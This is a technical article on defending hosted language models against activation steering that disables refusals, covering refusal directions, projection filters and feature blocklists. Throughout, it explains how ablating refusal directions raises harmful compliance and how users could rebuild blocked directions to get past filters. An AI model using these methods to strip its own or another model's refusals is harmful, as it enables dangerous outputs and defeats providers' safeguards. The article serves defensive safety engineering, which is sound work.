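# Blocking refusal-related features and filtering user steering vectors in hosted language models

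## What a steering interface exposes and what the provider restricts

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering the numbers inside the model while it runs, rather than by rewording the prompt or retraining the model. Companies train their chat models to refuse harmful requests, and much of that behaviour depends on patterns in these numbers. A provider that lets customers steer a model it hosts may therefore also give them a way to switch off refusals.

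A provider can restrict steering in three ways. It can remove harm and refusal features from the set that customers can adjust. It can cap steering strength. It can also check the vectors that customers submit, and reject or clean those that point along directions known to control refusal. A persistent user may still get around any of these restrictions by combining permitted directions to rebuild a blocked one, or by finding one that the provider missed.

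### The residual stream and the steering vector

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a vector, which is a list of numbers. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the vector has 4,096 entries. It starts as a fixed code for the token and then passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. This running vector is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts it into probabilities for the next token.

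Because the layers work by adding, anything else that software adds along the way stays in the stream for later layers to read. Steering relies on this. At a chosen layer the software replaces the activation x as follows:

x → x + αv

Here v is the steering vector, a fixed list of numbers with as many entries as x, and α is the steering coefficient, a single number that sets the strength. Steering pushes the output towards whatever v represents if α is positive and away from it if α is negative. The model receives only the product αv, so doubling α has the same effect as doubling every entry in v. A limit on α therefore limits the steering strength only if the provider also fixes the magnitude of v, and vice versa.

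There are several ways to get a useful v, and the simplest is subtraction. Goedecke's harmless example in *DeepSeek-V4-Flash means LLM steering is interesting again* is to run a hundred prompts through the model, run them again with "respond tersely" attached, and subtract the first set of activations from the second. Adding that difference to the activations for another prompt should make the reply shorter.

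A costlier way is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large set. It has two halves. The encoder takes an activation x and computes a strength fᵢ(x) for every direction in the set, nearly all of them zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild x from the few that remain:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

The vector b is a constant offset, and each dᵢ is a fixed direction that the network learned in training. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt activation and the use of many directions at once, and researchers hope that each direction will therefore stand for something a person can recognise. They call each direction a feature and the full set a dictionary. To label a feature, a researcher or, more often, another language model reads the passages on which it is most active and writes a short description.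 To steer with a feature, the software uses its dᵢ as the steering vector. If a user picks several features, the software adds all their vectors, each multiplied by its own coefficient.

The best-known example is *Golden Gate Claude*. Anthropic had found millions of features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, including one that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. In 2024 it amplified that feature and let the public talk to the modified model for 24 hours. A menu of steering features doesn't have to come from an SAE. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) steered open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) with the fixed vectors that single neurons write into the residual stream. These worked about as well as trained methods. Deleting a feature from an SAE dictionary therefore removes only one description of a behaviour, and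 the model's neurons may provide others.

### The refusal direction

The subtraction recipe also works on refusal. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones. They averaged the activations over each set and subtracted one average from the other:

r = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

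This is a difference-in-means vector. The calculation yields one candidate for every layer and token position examined, and the team kept the candidate that controlled refusal best on held-out prompts while changing the model's other behavior least. The procedure needed only a few hundred prompts and no training, so a provider can easily find the direction in its own model, as can anyone else who can read that model's activations.

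They then tested the vector in both directions on 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. Adding r at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, on the ground that the information could be dangerous. For the opposite test the researchers used directional ablation, which removes from every activation its component along the chosen direction. If r̂ is r rescaled to length 1, the operation is

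x → x − (r̂ · x) r̂

where r̂ · x is the dot product, a single number giving how much of x lies along r̂. The researchers applied this at every layer and every token. Without it the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions from a public benchmark, JailbreakBench. With it, refusals fell and unsafe answers appeared, with little effect on the models' other abilities. From the two tests together Arditi and colleagues concluded that a single direction was both necessary and sufficient for refusal in these models.

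Most steering interfaces add a scaled vector to the activations (x + αv), which shifts every activation by the same amount. Directional ablation is stronger because it subtracts however much of the direction each activation contains. Subtracting a fixed multiple of a refusal direction is less precise, but it also shifts activations away from refusal. A provider should therefore consider which operations it exposes as well as which vectors.

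Arditi and colleagues scored the replies in two ways. One method counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". The other used Llama Guard 2, a model trained to recognise harmful content, to check the reply. The first method cannot distinguish a harmful answer from gibberish, since neither contains a refusal phrase. A provider mainly needs to know the harmful compliance rate (many papers call it attack success rate), which is the share of harmful requests that the model answers instead of refusing. Counting phrases alone will give an inaccurate rate.

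The single-direction account of refusal comes from the 2024 result. It made a projection filter look feasible because a steering vector is easy to check against one direction. Later work has revised the account, with evidence that several directions can control refusal in the same model.

### Cosine and projection

The third restriction depends on measuring how far a submitted vector points along a refusal direction. For a two-dimensional example, suppose the mean activation is (5, 2) on harmful prompts and (1, 2) on harmless ones. The refusal direction is the difference, r = (4, 0), which becomes r̂ = (1, 0) when rescaled to length 1.

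Suppose a user submits v = (3, 4), which has length 5. Its component along r̂, also called its projection, is 3. The cosine of the angle between v and r̂ is the component divided by the length, 3/5 or 0.6. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are perpendicular, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. The provider can reject v if it considers 0.6 too high, or clean v by subtracting its component along r̂, which leaves (0, 4). Cleaning is the same calculation as directional ablation, but the provider applies it once to the user's vector instead of to the model's activations.

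A check on steering vectors has to account for both sign and length. The vector (−3, 4) has a cosine of −0.6 and pushes against refusal. The vector (3, 4) does the same if the user gives it a negative coefficient, so a check of the vector alone cannot determine which way the user is pushing. The vector (6, 8) has the same cosine as (3, 4) but twice the component, because cosine depends only on direction, while the component also depends on length.

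Real activations have thousands of dimensions, and two random vectors in d dimensions are almost perpendicular when d is large, with a cosine typically about 1/√d in size. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has 4,096 dimensions, that is about 0.016. A cosine of 0.2 is about thirteen times larger than that, though it would look like a weak relation in a two-dimensional drawing.

When the provider knows several refusal directions, it checks the user's steering vector against the subspace they span, called the blocked subspace. It finds a set of mutually perpendicular unit vectors that span the same subspace and subtracts the steering vector's component along each one. The resulting vector adds nothing to the blocked subspace at the layer where the software inserts it. The geometry guarantees this only at that layer, because later layers compute from the altered stream and may still write less of the refusal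 direction than they would have without steering.

### Menus of features and interfaces that accept any vector

Some steering services let the user choose from a menu of labelled features and set a coefficient for each. Ember, which the interpretability company Goodfire launched in December 2024, worked this way. According to Goodfire's *Quickstart*, users could search the labels, find features by comparing two datasets, or describe the behaviour they wanted and let the software choose features. They could also make an edit conditional on other features and see which features were active in a conversation. Users sent no vectors, so every steering direction came from the provider's dictionary.

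A steering interface can let users choose from existing features, accept any vector of the right length, or do both. Neuronpedia's *Steering*, the guide to a public research site, describes both options: users can search for a feature by its description, or sign in and upload a vector made elsewhere. By default, the site multiplies the vector by a strength and adds the result to the model's activations. It also offers methods that rescale or cap the activations' component along a vector.

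The three restrictions fit the two interfaces differently.

| Restriction | Menu of labelled features | Any vector |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist (features the provider removes) | Applies directly | Has nothing to act on |
| Cap on steering strength | Applies to each coefficient and to the sum | Applies to the length of αv |
| Projection filter | Possible, on the combined vector | The main check available |

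When users choose from a menu of features, the provider can inspect each feature in advance but cannot test every combination. An open vector interface lets users upload their own vectors, so the provider can judge each list of several thousand numbers only when the request arrives. A service that offers both has to apply the projection filter to uploads even if its blocklist is excellent, because a user who has the vector of a removed feature could otherwise upload it.

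### What the user knows and what the provider wants

How well these restrictions hold depends on what the user can see. A user with the least access sees only the replies, perhaps the feature labels, and whether the service accepted the request. This user has to look for ways around the restrictions by trial and error, and rate limits slow that down. Neuronpedia, for example, allows 240 steering requests an hour.

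A better-informed user also has the dictionary, which contains the vector for each feature. This user can calculate cosines between features without sending the provider any requests it could notice. Providers often make the dictionary available themselves. The software behind Neuronpedia includes a function that returns a feature's raw vector, according to the page for its *Inference Server*. Goodfire published the SAEs for both of Ember's models on 10 January 2025, less than three weeks after it launched the service. Releasing this information is reasonable for a research tool and helps people who study safety, but it means the provider cannot assume that removing a feature from the menu keeps users from knowing what it contained.

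Users who have the model's weights, its learned parameters, are the best able to get around restrictions. With enough hardware, they can calculate refusal directions, test steering vectors against a copy of the filter, and run the model without the provider. Restrictions on a hosted open-weight model therefore protect only the hosted service. They still have some value when the model is too large for most people to run, but the case for them is much stronger when the weights are secret.

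Users in all three positions can be adaptive, meaning they know or infer the restrictions and adjust to them. A provider is safer assuming that its users know more than they probably do. Dictionaries leak or get published, and a filter that works only while its directions stay secret will fail without warning.

The provider has two conflicting aims. It wants a low harmful compliance rate under steering, ideally no higher than the same model's rate without steering. It also wants benign steering to keep working, so it can't meet the first aim by simply closing the service. Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* (November 2024) gives examples of what customers could lose: a slider for how concise replies are, separate styles for ten customer groups without ten separate prompts, and edits that take effect only in certain situations.

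How much that loss matters is open to dispute. *The Eiffel Tower Llama* reports that steering with SAE features, even after refinement, worked less well than a plain instruction in the system prompt (the standing text that a developer places before the conversation). Goedecke likewise expects prompts to match most of what steering can do, but passes on a correction from readers, who said that steering can change some trained-in behaviour that prompting cannot and gave refusal as their main example. If they are right, steering has its clearest advantage over prompting in the use that providers most want to prevent, so a provider could restrict steering quite heavily before ordinary customers lost much.

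Refusal features also have legitimate uses. Goodfire built a version of a model that detected signs of a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around refusals) and then turned up its refusal feature. The company reported that this made the model drastically more robust to prompts from StrongREJECT, a jailbreak test set, without reducing performance or speed or adding expense. A blocklist that removes the refusal feature entirely also removes this defence. Allowing users to steer the feature only in the positive direction would preserve it. They could then make the model refuse too much, which is a nuisance but seldom dangerous.

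### Where hosted steering exists

Few services have offered this kind of access, and two of them claim to have been first. Neuronpedia dates its interpretability API to March 2024, while Goodfire introduced Ember that December as the first hosted one. Ember supported Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, and followed a research preview on Llama 3 8B described in Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3*. It is also the clearest case of a provider restricting which features users can steer, because Goodfire removed features associated with harmful content before release. Ember is no longer an active service. In February 2026 Goodfire added a notice to its website that the SAE demonstration and the API were deprecated. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* describes its later product, Silico, as a platform where customers study and debug their own models, so there is little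 need to protect a provider's model from its users.

Neuronpedia still offers steering on open-weight models, as does the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research service. NDIF says it hosts Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 models for public use. Users send it code that runs inside the model's computation, and NDIF says this code can access activations, gradients and parameters. *NDIF resilient ecosystem* calls this arrangement structured access, in which researchers can change a large model "without taking custody of the weights". This interface is much broader than a menu or a vector slot, and none of the three restrictions was designed for it.

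The one known precedent among closed frontier models, the strongest systems whose weights their makers keep secret, is Anthropic's Beta Steering API. Developers could apply to join the trial, which The Decoder also reported in *Anthropic's "Beta Steering API" offers developers a sneak peek at the future*. The API gave access to only "a subset of Claude's internal features", and Anthropic did not publish how it chose the subset. The other protections were contractual: applicants agreed not to use steering to cause harm or to bypass Claude's ethical training, and accepted that Anthropic could monitor their use and withdraw access at any time.

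As of December 2026, no closed frontier provider is known to offer activation steering to outsiders. The evidence is fairly direct for Anthropic, whose *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list no such feature from October 2024 to 9 November 2026. A July 2026 entry mentions "steering" Claude Opus 5, but it means a setting for how much effort the model spends. Anthropic has steered its models internally, for instance in its study of social bias, *Evaluating feature steering* (2024).

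The evidence for OpenAI and Google is second-hand. Goedecke writes that only OpenAI could expose steering vectors for GPT-5.5, and an MIT Technology Review article of April 2026, *This startup’s new mechanistic interpretability tool lets you debug LLMs*, notes that most people cannot look inside ChatGPT or Gemini. The most recent statement is in *LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 4 December 2026), which reviews experiments that insert concepts into a model's activations and ask whether the model notices. Shiller reports that nobody outside the leading companies can directly test the models most likely to notice. Selected researchers could have private access that leaves no public trace, but public evidence on how these restrictions perform must come almost entirely from open-weight models, where the user in the experiment can see everything.

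## Finding the refusal directions to block

A projection filter can block only the directions that the provider has found. To build the blocked subspace, the provider runs its model on chosen prompts, calculates candidate refusal directions from the activations, tests which candidates change the model's behaviour, and combines the ones that do into a set of perpendicular vectors.

### Choosing the prompts

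The sets of harmful and harmless prompts used in the difference-in-means calculation can be small. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) repeatedly drew 32 prompts of each type from each source. Directions computed from different draws within a source were almost the same, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.96 or higher for every source.

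The direction depends much more on the kind of prompt used to find it. A direction from the team's large training collection had a cosine of only about 0.70 with one from XSTest, a separate benchmark. A direction from harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused was nearly perpendicular to the usual one, with a cosine of about 0.10.

The two sets should also resemble each other in everything except harm. If the harmful prompts are mostly about weapons and the harmless ones mostly about cooking, the difference between the averages will contain topic as well as refusal. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, avoided this by pairing each harmful request with a harmless one of similar topic and sentence structure. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that in a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the difference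 in means picked up the topic of the question and how current it was, while a trained classifier mostly avoided both. That study looked at a model declining to answer because it did not know, so the problem may be larger or smaller for safety refusals. If topic content gets into the blocked subspace, the block will also stop some harmless steering by customers.

Joad and colleagues checked whether topic could explain their results. They sorted their prompts into 18 subject areas and found that every kind of refusal included prompts from many of them. They also rewrote prompts to keep the subject but invite a different kind of refusal, then rebuilt the directions. In four of six tests, steering with the rebuilt direction shifted the model's stated reasons towards the new kind. In the clearest case, the number of responses giving the new kind of reason rose from 6 out of 50 to 26. The other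 two tests showed no shift. Topic therefore probably does not account for most of the differences they found.

### Choosing the token position and layer

Arditi and colleagues chose among candidate directions from different layers and token positions by measuring how much removing each one lowered refusal of harmful prompts, how much adding it raised refusal of harmless ones, and how much removing it changed the model's predictions on harmless prompts. Among the candidates that passed the last two tests, they kept the one whose removal lowered refusal most. They also excluded the last layers, where a direction may only suppress the opening words of a refusal, such as "I". *COSMIC* (2025) automates the choice with similar filters.

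The best token position can change when a company trains a model further. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) applied the same selection method to three training stages of Llama 3.1 8B. The selected layer was the same at every stage, but the token position differed. A provider should therefore repeat the search after every model update.

These rules suit a researcher who wants one clean direction, but a provider should be less strict. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner et al., 2025) reports that only one candidate passed them in Qwen 2.5 7B. Some rejected candidates may still weaken refusal while damaging the model's other abilities, and a user who wants a single harmful answer might accept that damage. The provider therefore has good reason to keep every candidate that lowers refusal, at every layer where it allows steering.

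### Directions for eleven kinds of refusal

Chat models refuse for many reasons besides safety. Joad and colleagues took 11 categories of refusal from four public datasets and calculated a direction for each in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Six categories concern safety or content policy, including hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Two cover requests beyond the model's abilities, such as transcribing audio or describing its own childhood. Two more cover incomplete questions and questions with no definite answer. The last covers over-refusal, or refusing harmless requests.

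On Gemma, pairs of the 11 directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. The closest pair, hate speech and help with crimes, reached 0.92. The directions for incomplete requests and over-refusal were almost perpendicular, at −0.06. The safety and content-policy directions formed one cluster, and those for inability and missing information formed another.

The team then added each direction to the activations and tested the model on 200 prompts, half of them harmful. They had picked the prompts so that, before steering, the model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. Strong steering along any of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse 92% to 100% of the harmful prompts and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones. The other two models behaved similarly, except that the direction for incomplete requests had a weaker effect on Llama and almost none on Qwen. Joad and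 colleagues concluded that the directions act as one shared control over whether the model refuses, and differ mainly in how they make it refuse. For example, steering Gemma along the direction for requests that treat it as a person made it explain that it was an AI and could not act in the world.

The 11 directions have the most similar effects under strong steering. At a moderate strength, they all made Gemma refuse at least 91% of harmful prompts, but it also refused between 38% and 82% of harmless ones, depending on the direction. These tests also steered the model towards refusal, while a provider is worried about users steering it away from refusal.

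Removing directions is more informative for that purpose. When the team removed a single safety direction from the activations, over-refusal fell almost to zero. Gemma refused at most 15% of the prompts in any safety category, though Llama still refused 43% of one set of safety prompts. In the four non-safety categories, the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests, except that Llama and Qwen refused fewer of the incomplete ones (11% and 15%). The team chose all of these prompts because Gemma refused them, so the figures for Llama and Qwen are not before-and-after comparisons. They still suggest that a filter built from one safety direction would leave part of the refusal behaviour unprotected.

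Joad and colleagues also removed each category's direction in turn and tested the model on refused prompts from all the categories. On Gemma, ten of the 11 directions turned fewer than 5% of refusals into non-refusals, and the other turned 14%. Removing a direction computed from a broader mix of prompts turned 81% on Gemma, 70% on Llama and 87% on Qwen. These figures come from the best of several methods. Using three prompts from each category, averaged over five random draws, gave only 35% to 46%.

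The exact prompts used to find a refusal direction can matter a great deal. On Gemma, two sets of prompts from the same dataset produced two different directions. Removing one turned 2% of refusals into non-refusals, while removing the other turned 76%. The provider should therefore build candidate directions from several prompt sets and test how each one changes the harmful compliance rate, not only the refusal rate.

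Features found with sparse autoencoders may explain why such different directions can have similar effects. For each category, Joad and colleagues ranked the features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. About 5% of all features were in the top 1,000 for every category. They describe these as a shared core, with smaller groups of features that affect the style or subject of a refusal. They studied models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and make no claim about much larger ones.

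### Refusal cones and representational independence

Averaging activations finds only directions along which the two sets of prompts differ on average. Wollschläger and colleagues instead searched for directions by their effects. They started from a random vector and adjusted it until adding it made the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it made the model answer harmful ones while leaving replies to harmless ones mostly unchanged.

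The searched directions were at least as effective as the averaged ones in most of the seven models tested. Without intervention, the models' harmful compliance rates on JailbreakBench were between 0.3% and 9%. Subtracting the averaged direction raised them to between 55% and 74%, and subtracting the searched direction to between 55% and 79%. Most steering interfaces expose subtraction, so a provider should find directions by searching as well as by averaging.

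The team then looked for whole regions of refusal directions. It trained sets of perpendicular unit vectors b₁, b₂, … so that every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + …, with every λ zero or positive (and at least one above zero)

would control refusal. Such a region is a cone. In two dimensions it is the quarter of the plane between two perpendicular arrows. The ban on negative weights matters because a negative amount of one direction could cancel the effect of another.

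Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of refusal directions with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. They sampled 256 directions from each cone and measured how often the model complied with harmful requests after each direction was removed. More of the sampled directions had weak effects in the larger cones, so the claim that every direction in a cone mediates refusal is less accurate at five dimensions than at two. Larger Qwen models supported larger cones, perhaps because their residual streams have more dimensions (5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter model, against 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model).

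A projection filter would block the whole space spanned by the cone's vectors, including combinations with both positive and negative weights that may be unrelated to refusal. Blocking these combinations would prevent a little harmless steering but keep the check simple.

The vectors that define a cone are perpendicular, but their effects are not independent. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction. When they removed this new direction from the activations, the difference-in-means direction became weaker in later layers. Removing the difference-in-means direction likewise weakened the new one.

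A steering vector perpendicular to every blocked direction can still reduce the activation's components along those directions in later layers. Suppose an activation has a component of 1 along each of two perpendicular directions, v and r. A later layer adds the two components, subtracts 1, and adds the result to the v component if it is positive. Normally the result is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, which raises the v component to 2. If r is removed before that layer, the result is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and the v component stays at 1. Removing r therefore halves the final v component, even though r is perpendicular to v.

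The team therefore proposed a stricter test, called representational independence. Two directions a and b pass if, at every layer,

cos(x, a) = cos(x′, a),

where x is the normal activation and x′ is the activation when b is removed throughout the model, and if the same holds with a and b exchanged. In practice the search only made the differences small, and it ignored the last tenth of the layers.

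Even so, the team found several directions that were nearly independent of the difference-in-means direction and of one another. Each new direction was less effective than the last, but removing it still raised harmful compliance clearly more than removing a random vector. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions together had a larger effect, and removing four or more was more effective than removing the difference-in-means direction. Removing several difference-in-means directions taken from different layers brought no such gain. A provider that blocks many versions of the difference-in-means direction may therefore gain little extra protection.

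### What the studies agree on

Joad and colleagues describe one shared control over refusal, whereas Wollschläger and colleagues describe several separate mechanisms, but they studied different things. Joad and colleagues varied the reason for refusing and averaged the activations, while Wollschläger and colleagues used only harmful requests and searched for any direction that controlled refusal. Both found that a model has several refusal directions that differ widely in angle yet can produce similar behaviour, and that the usual safety direction does not account for all of the model's refusals.

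More than one direction can switch refusal off, which is compatible with the 2024 finding that a single direction is enough. A user needs only one that works, but the provider has to block all of them. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) found that one direction was enough to control safety refusals in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B, and that adding more brought little improvement. However, different methods of calculating the direction gave distinct directions that worked about equally well.

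Wang and colleagues also studied models instructed to refuse everything, including harmless requests, and found that even five directions could not reliably control that behaviour. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that activations during over-refusal spread over more dimensions than those during refusal of harmful requests. A provider that cares mainly about safety refusals therefore has an easier task.

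Model size may make it harder. Winninger trained a nonlinear classifier to separate harmful from harmless prompts, and took the directions along which its output changed fastest. Removing them from Qwen3 models gave these harmful compliance rates:

| Model | None removed | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20% | 73% | 72% | 94% |
| Qwen3 4B | 2% | 52% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 20% | 62% | 73% |
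| Qwen3 14B | 0% | 6% | 17% | 19% |

Removing up to ten random directions left refusal unchanged in the two largest models, so damage to the model alone does not explain the effect. The 14B result is hard to interpret because that model's refusals may depend on many more directions, or the method may have missed the important ones. Either way, those five directions would be a poor basis for a filter on that model.

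### Combining directions into one subspace

Once the provider has several directions that work, it applies the Gram–Schmidt procedure to turn them into an orthonormal basis, the set of perpendicular unit vectors that the filter uses. It keeps the first direction as it is. It subtracts from the second direction the component along the first, then rescales the result to length 1. It treats each later direction the same way, subtracting the components along all the basis vectors already found.

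Take two refusal directions of length 1 with a cosine of 0.5:

r₁ = (1, 0) and r₂ = (0.5, 0.87)

Subtracting the component along r₁ from r₂ leaves (0, 0.87). A filter that blocked only r₁ would therefore let through 87% of the length of r₂. In general, two directions of length 1 with cosine c leave

√(1 − c²)

of the second after the filter removes the first. Rescaling (0, 0.87) gives (0, 1), and the basis is u₁ = (1, 0) and u₂ = (0, 1). The filter can now remove both directions from a submitted vector v:

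v → v − (u₁ · v)u₁ − (u₂ · v)u₂

The rescaling and subtraction are necessary because using r₁ and r₂ directly in that formula would subtract their shared part twice. For v = (1, 0), the result would be about (−0.25, −0.43), which still lies entirely inside the space the provider meant to block.

The cosines that Joad and colleagues measured on Gemma show how much a one-direction filter would miss:

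| Blocked direction | Other direction | Cosine | Length of the other that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Help with crimes | 0.92 | 40% |
| General safety | Hate speech | 0.70 | 72% |
| General safety | Requests beyond the model's abilities | 0.30 | 95% |
| General safety | Incomplete requests | 0.13 | 99% |

The part of a new direction left over after removing its overlap with the basis may be only noise. For example, two estimates of the same direction from different samples of prompts might have a cosine of 0.98. The leftover is then 20% of the second estimate's length, although that estimate contains nothing new. Rescaling the leftover to full length would make the provider block a direction that came from sampling error. Before adding a short leftover to the basis, the provider should check that new prompts produce the same leftover and that it affects refusal.

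The provider can also build a subspace from many pairs of prompts. Wang and colleagues subtracted one prompt's activation from the other's in each pair, stacked the differences in a matrix, and used singular value decomposition (SVD) to find the perpendicular directions that best fit them. A related method, principal component analysis (PCA), subtracts the average difference first. That average is the difference-in-means direction, so PCA can discard the direction the provider is looking for. This may be why SVD gave effective control of safety refusals in Llama 3.1 8B and PCA did not.

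A larger blocked subspace costs little if customers' vectors are unrelated to it. A random vector in 4,096 dimensions has on average 1/4,096 of its squared length along any one direction. Removing five dimensions therefore leaves

1 − 5/4,096 ≈ 99.9%

of its squared length, and removing a hundred still leaves about 97.6%. Real steering vectors are not random, however. A customer who wants the model to ask for missing details, or to be franker about its limits, may need directions close to those for non-safety refusals. The provider might reasonably leave such directions out of the blocked subspace and accept the risk that they overlap with safety. How large a component to allow is a separate decision, made when it sets the filter's thresholds.

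### Looking for the next direction

Repeating the difference-in-means calculation on the same prompts doesn't find a second direction. Once the provider removes the first direction from every activation, the two sets of prompts have the same average activation, so the difference is zero. To find another direction, the provider has to change either the prompts, as Joad and colleagues did, or the method.

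Iterative nullspace projection is one such method. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, developed it to remove information such as gender from word vectors. For refusal, it would work as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier, which scores an activation by a weighted sum of its entries, to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.
2. Treat the classifier's weights as a direction, and remove that direction from all the activations.
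3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until no classifier does better than guessing the more common class.

Each new direction is perpendicular to the earlier ones, so rescaling them all to unit length gives an orthonormal basis. In the original experiment on gender, 35 rounds reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still recovered gender with 85% accuracy.

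Later work showed that so many rounds are often unnecessary. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess, under the usual training losses, if and only if every class has the same average. A linear classifier's average score for a class equals its score for the class average, so classes with equal averages get equal average scores. Removing the mean difference once is therefore enough for two classes. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one such projection worked about as well in practice as 35 rounds of the iterative method and disturbed the remaining space less.

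This result gives a provider only limited reassurance, because it applies to linear classifiers and to the data used, and a language model is not linear. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) repeats the warning that nonlinear predictors may still recover a concept after linear erasure. Ravfogel and colleagues add that a property can be hidden across a whole dataset and still be visible within a subgroup. Similarly, harmful and harmless prompts could have equal averages overall, while the averages for harmful and harmless prompts about fraud still differed.

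Detecting harm is also different from controlling refusal. A classifier may find a direction that distinguishes harmful prompts but has no effect on the reply. It may also miss a direction that does control refusal. The gradient search of Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts, and a linear classifier would find nothing there if the two averages were equal. The provider should test each new direction by steering with it, and should not rely on classifier accuracy to decide whether any refusal directions remain.

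### Deciding when to stop

Wang and colleagues offer one possible rule for when to stop removing directions. They define the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the smallest number of directions that reliably controls it. Each added direction should strengthen control up to that number and make little difference beyond it. A provider could remove one direction from its own model, then two, then three, and stop when the harmful compliance rate levels off.

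The rule measures how many directions are enough to control refusal, but a provider needs to know whether any others would work. For safety refusals in the two models Wang and colleagues tested, the rule would stop at one direction, although they had found several that worked.

The harmful compliance rate also levels off at different values depending on the method. In Winninger's comparison on Qwen 2.5 7B, removing either three or five directions found by the cone search gave a rate of 72%, so a provider using only that method might have stopped looking for more directions. Removing five directions found by Winninger's own method gave 96%.

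Another option is to rank directions by how strongly the classifier depends on them and drop those with low scores. Winninger found no clear relation between these scores and behaviour. The third and fourth directions in Qwen3 8B had little effect when added to the activations, although removing the leading directions together raised harmful compliance.

A more direct test is to search again in the space that remains. The provider requires each new candidate direction to be perpendicular to the whole blocked subspace, then steers the model with it to see whether harmful compliance rises. If it does, the provider adds the candidate to the blocked subspace and searches again. It can stop once several searches with different prompts, starting points and methods have failed. Winninger's method takes seconds on a laptop with a powerful graphics card, while the cone search takes hours on the same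 machine, so a provider can run many quick searches and some slow ones. Testing random vectors helps little, because nearly all of them are almost perpendicular to any refusal direction.

Even many failed searches for another refusal direction do not prove that none remains. Wollschläger and colleagues trained all their directions towards the same target replies, and they acknowledge that other regions controlling refusal may exist. If the provider blocks five of 4,096 dimensions, a user can still steer in the other 4,091, and some harmful steering may not involve a known refusal direction. The provider can record which searches it ran and how well the best remaining direction performed, but it cannot certify that the blocked subspace contains every refusal direction.

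## Choosing which features to remove from the dictionary

A provider that offers customers a menu of labelled features can leave out those related to refusal. A dictionary can hold tens of thousands of features, so the provider needs a rule for choosing which ones to block. The rule can be based on a feature's label, the prompts that activate it, its direction, or the effect of steering with it.

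### What Goodfire removed

Ember is the best-documented case. Before releasing it, Goodfire removed features associated with harmful or dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour. It also filtered user inputs and model outputs, and it invited safety researchers to request access to the removed features.

Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* reports that the company removed about 30% of the features for Llama 3.1 8B and about 3.5% of those for Llama 3.3 70B. Both figures include dead features, which are never active, so they are upper limits on the share removed for harm. The percentage may be higher for the smaller model simply because its dictionary had more dead features. Most of the harmful features related to graphic descriptions of criminal content, which Goodfire traced to the public chat conversations it had used to train the autoencoders.

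Goodfire did not publish the test it used to judge a feature harmful, or how often the model complied with harmful requests before and after the removal. Its three categories all describe content, and refusal is not named in any of them. The company's jailbreak defence worked by strengthening a refusal feature, so the dictionary Goodfire itself used contained at least one such feature.

A user can misuse steering by turning up a feature for violent content or by turning down a refusal feature, so harmful content and refusal need separate treatment. A provider could remove every feature for violent content and still let users turn down refusal.

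### Selecting by label

The easiest rule to apply is to search the labels for words such as "weapon" or "refusal". How well this works depends on how the provider made the labels. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* describes how the company labeled features for its research preview. Goodfire collected passages that activated each feature at various strengths and asked Claude what they had in common. It then tested whether a language model could use the label to tell a passage that activated the feature from one that did not. In a harder version of the test, the model had to pick the right passage from four, using features with similar labels.

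Both checks concern what activates a feature and don't involve steering with it, so even an accurate label may give little information about how the feature affects a reply.

Goodfire also found that its labelling could go wrong for many of the most influential features. These are often active on punctuation or on special tokens, such as the markers between speakers' turns, and Claude tended to label them as features about those tokens. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, found that refusal features were most active on such tokens at the end of the prompt. A feature that controls refusal could therefore have a label about formatting, and a keyword search would miss it and leave it available to users.

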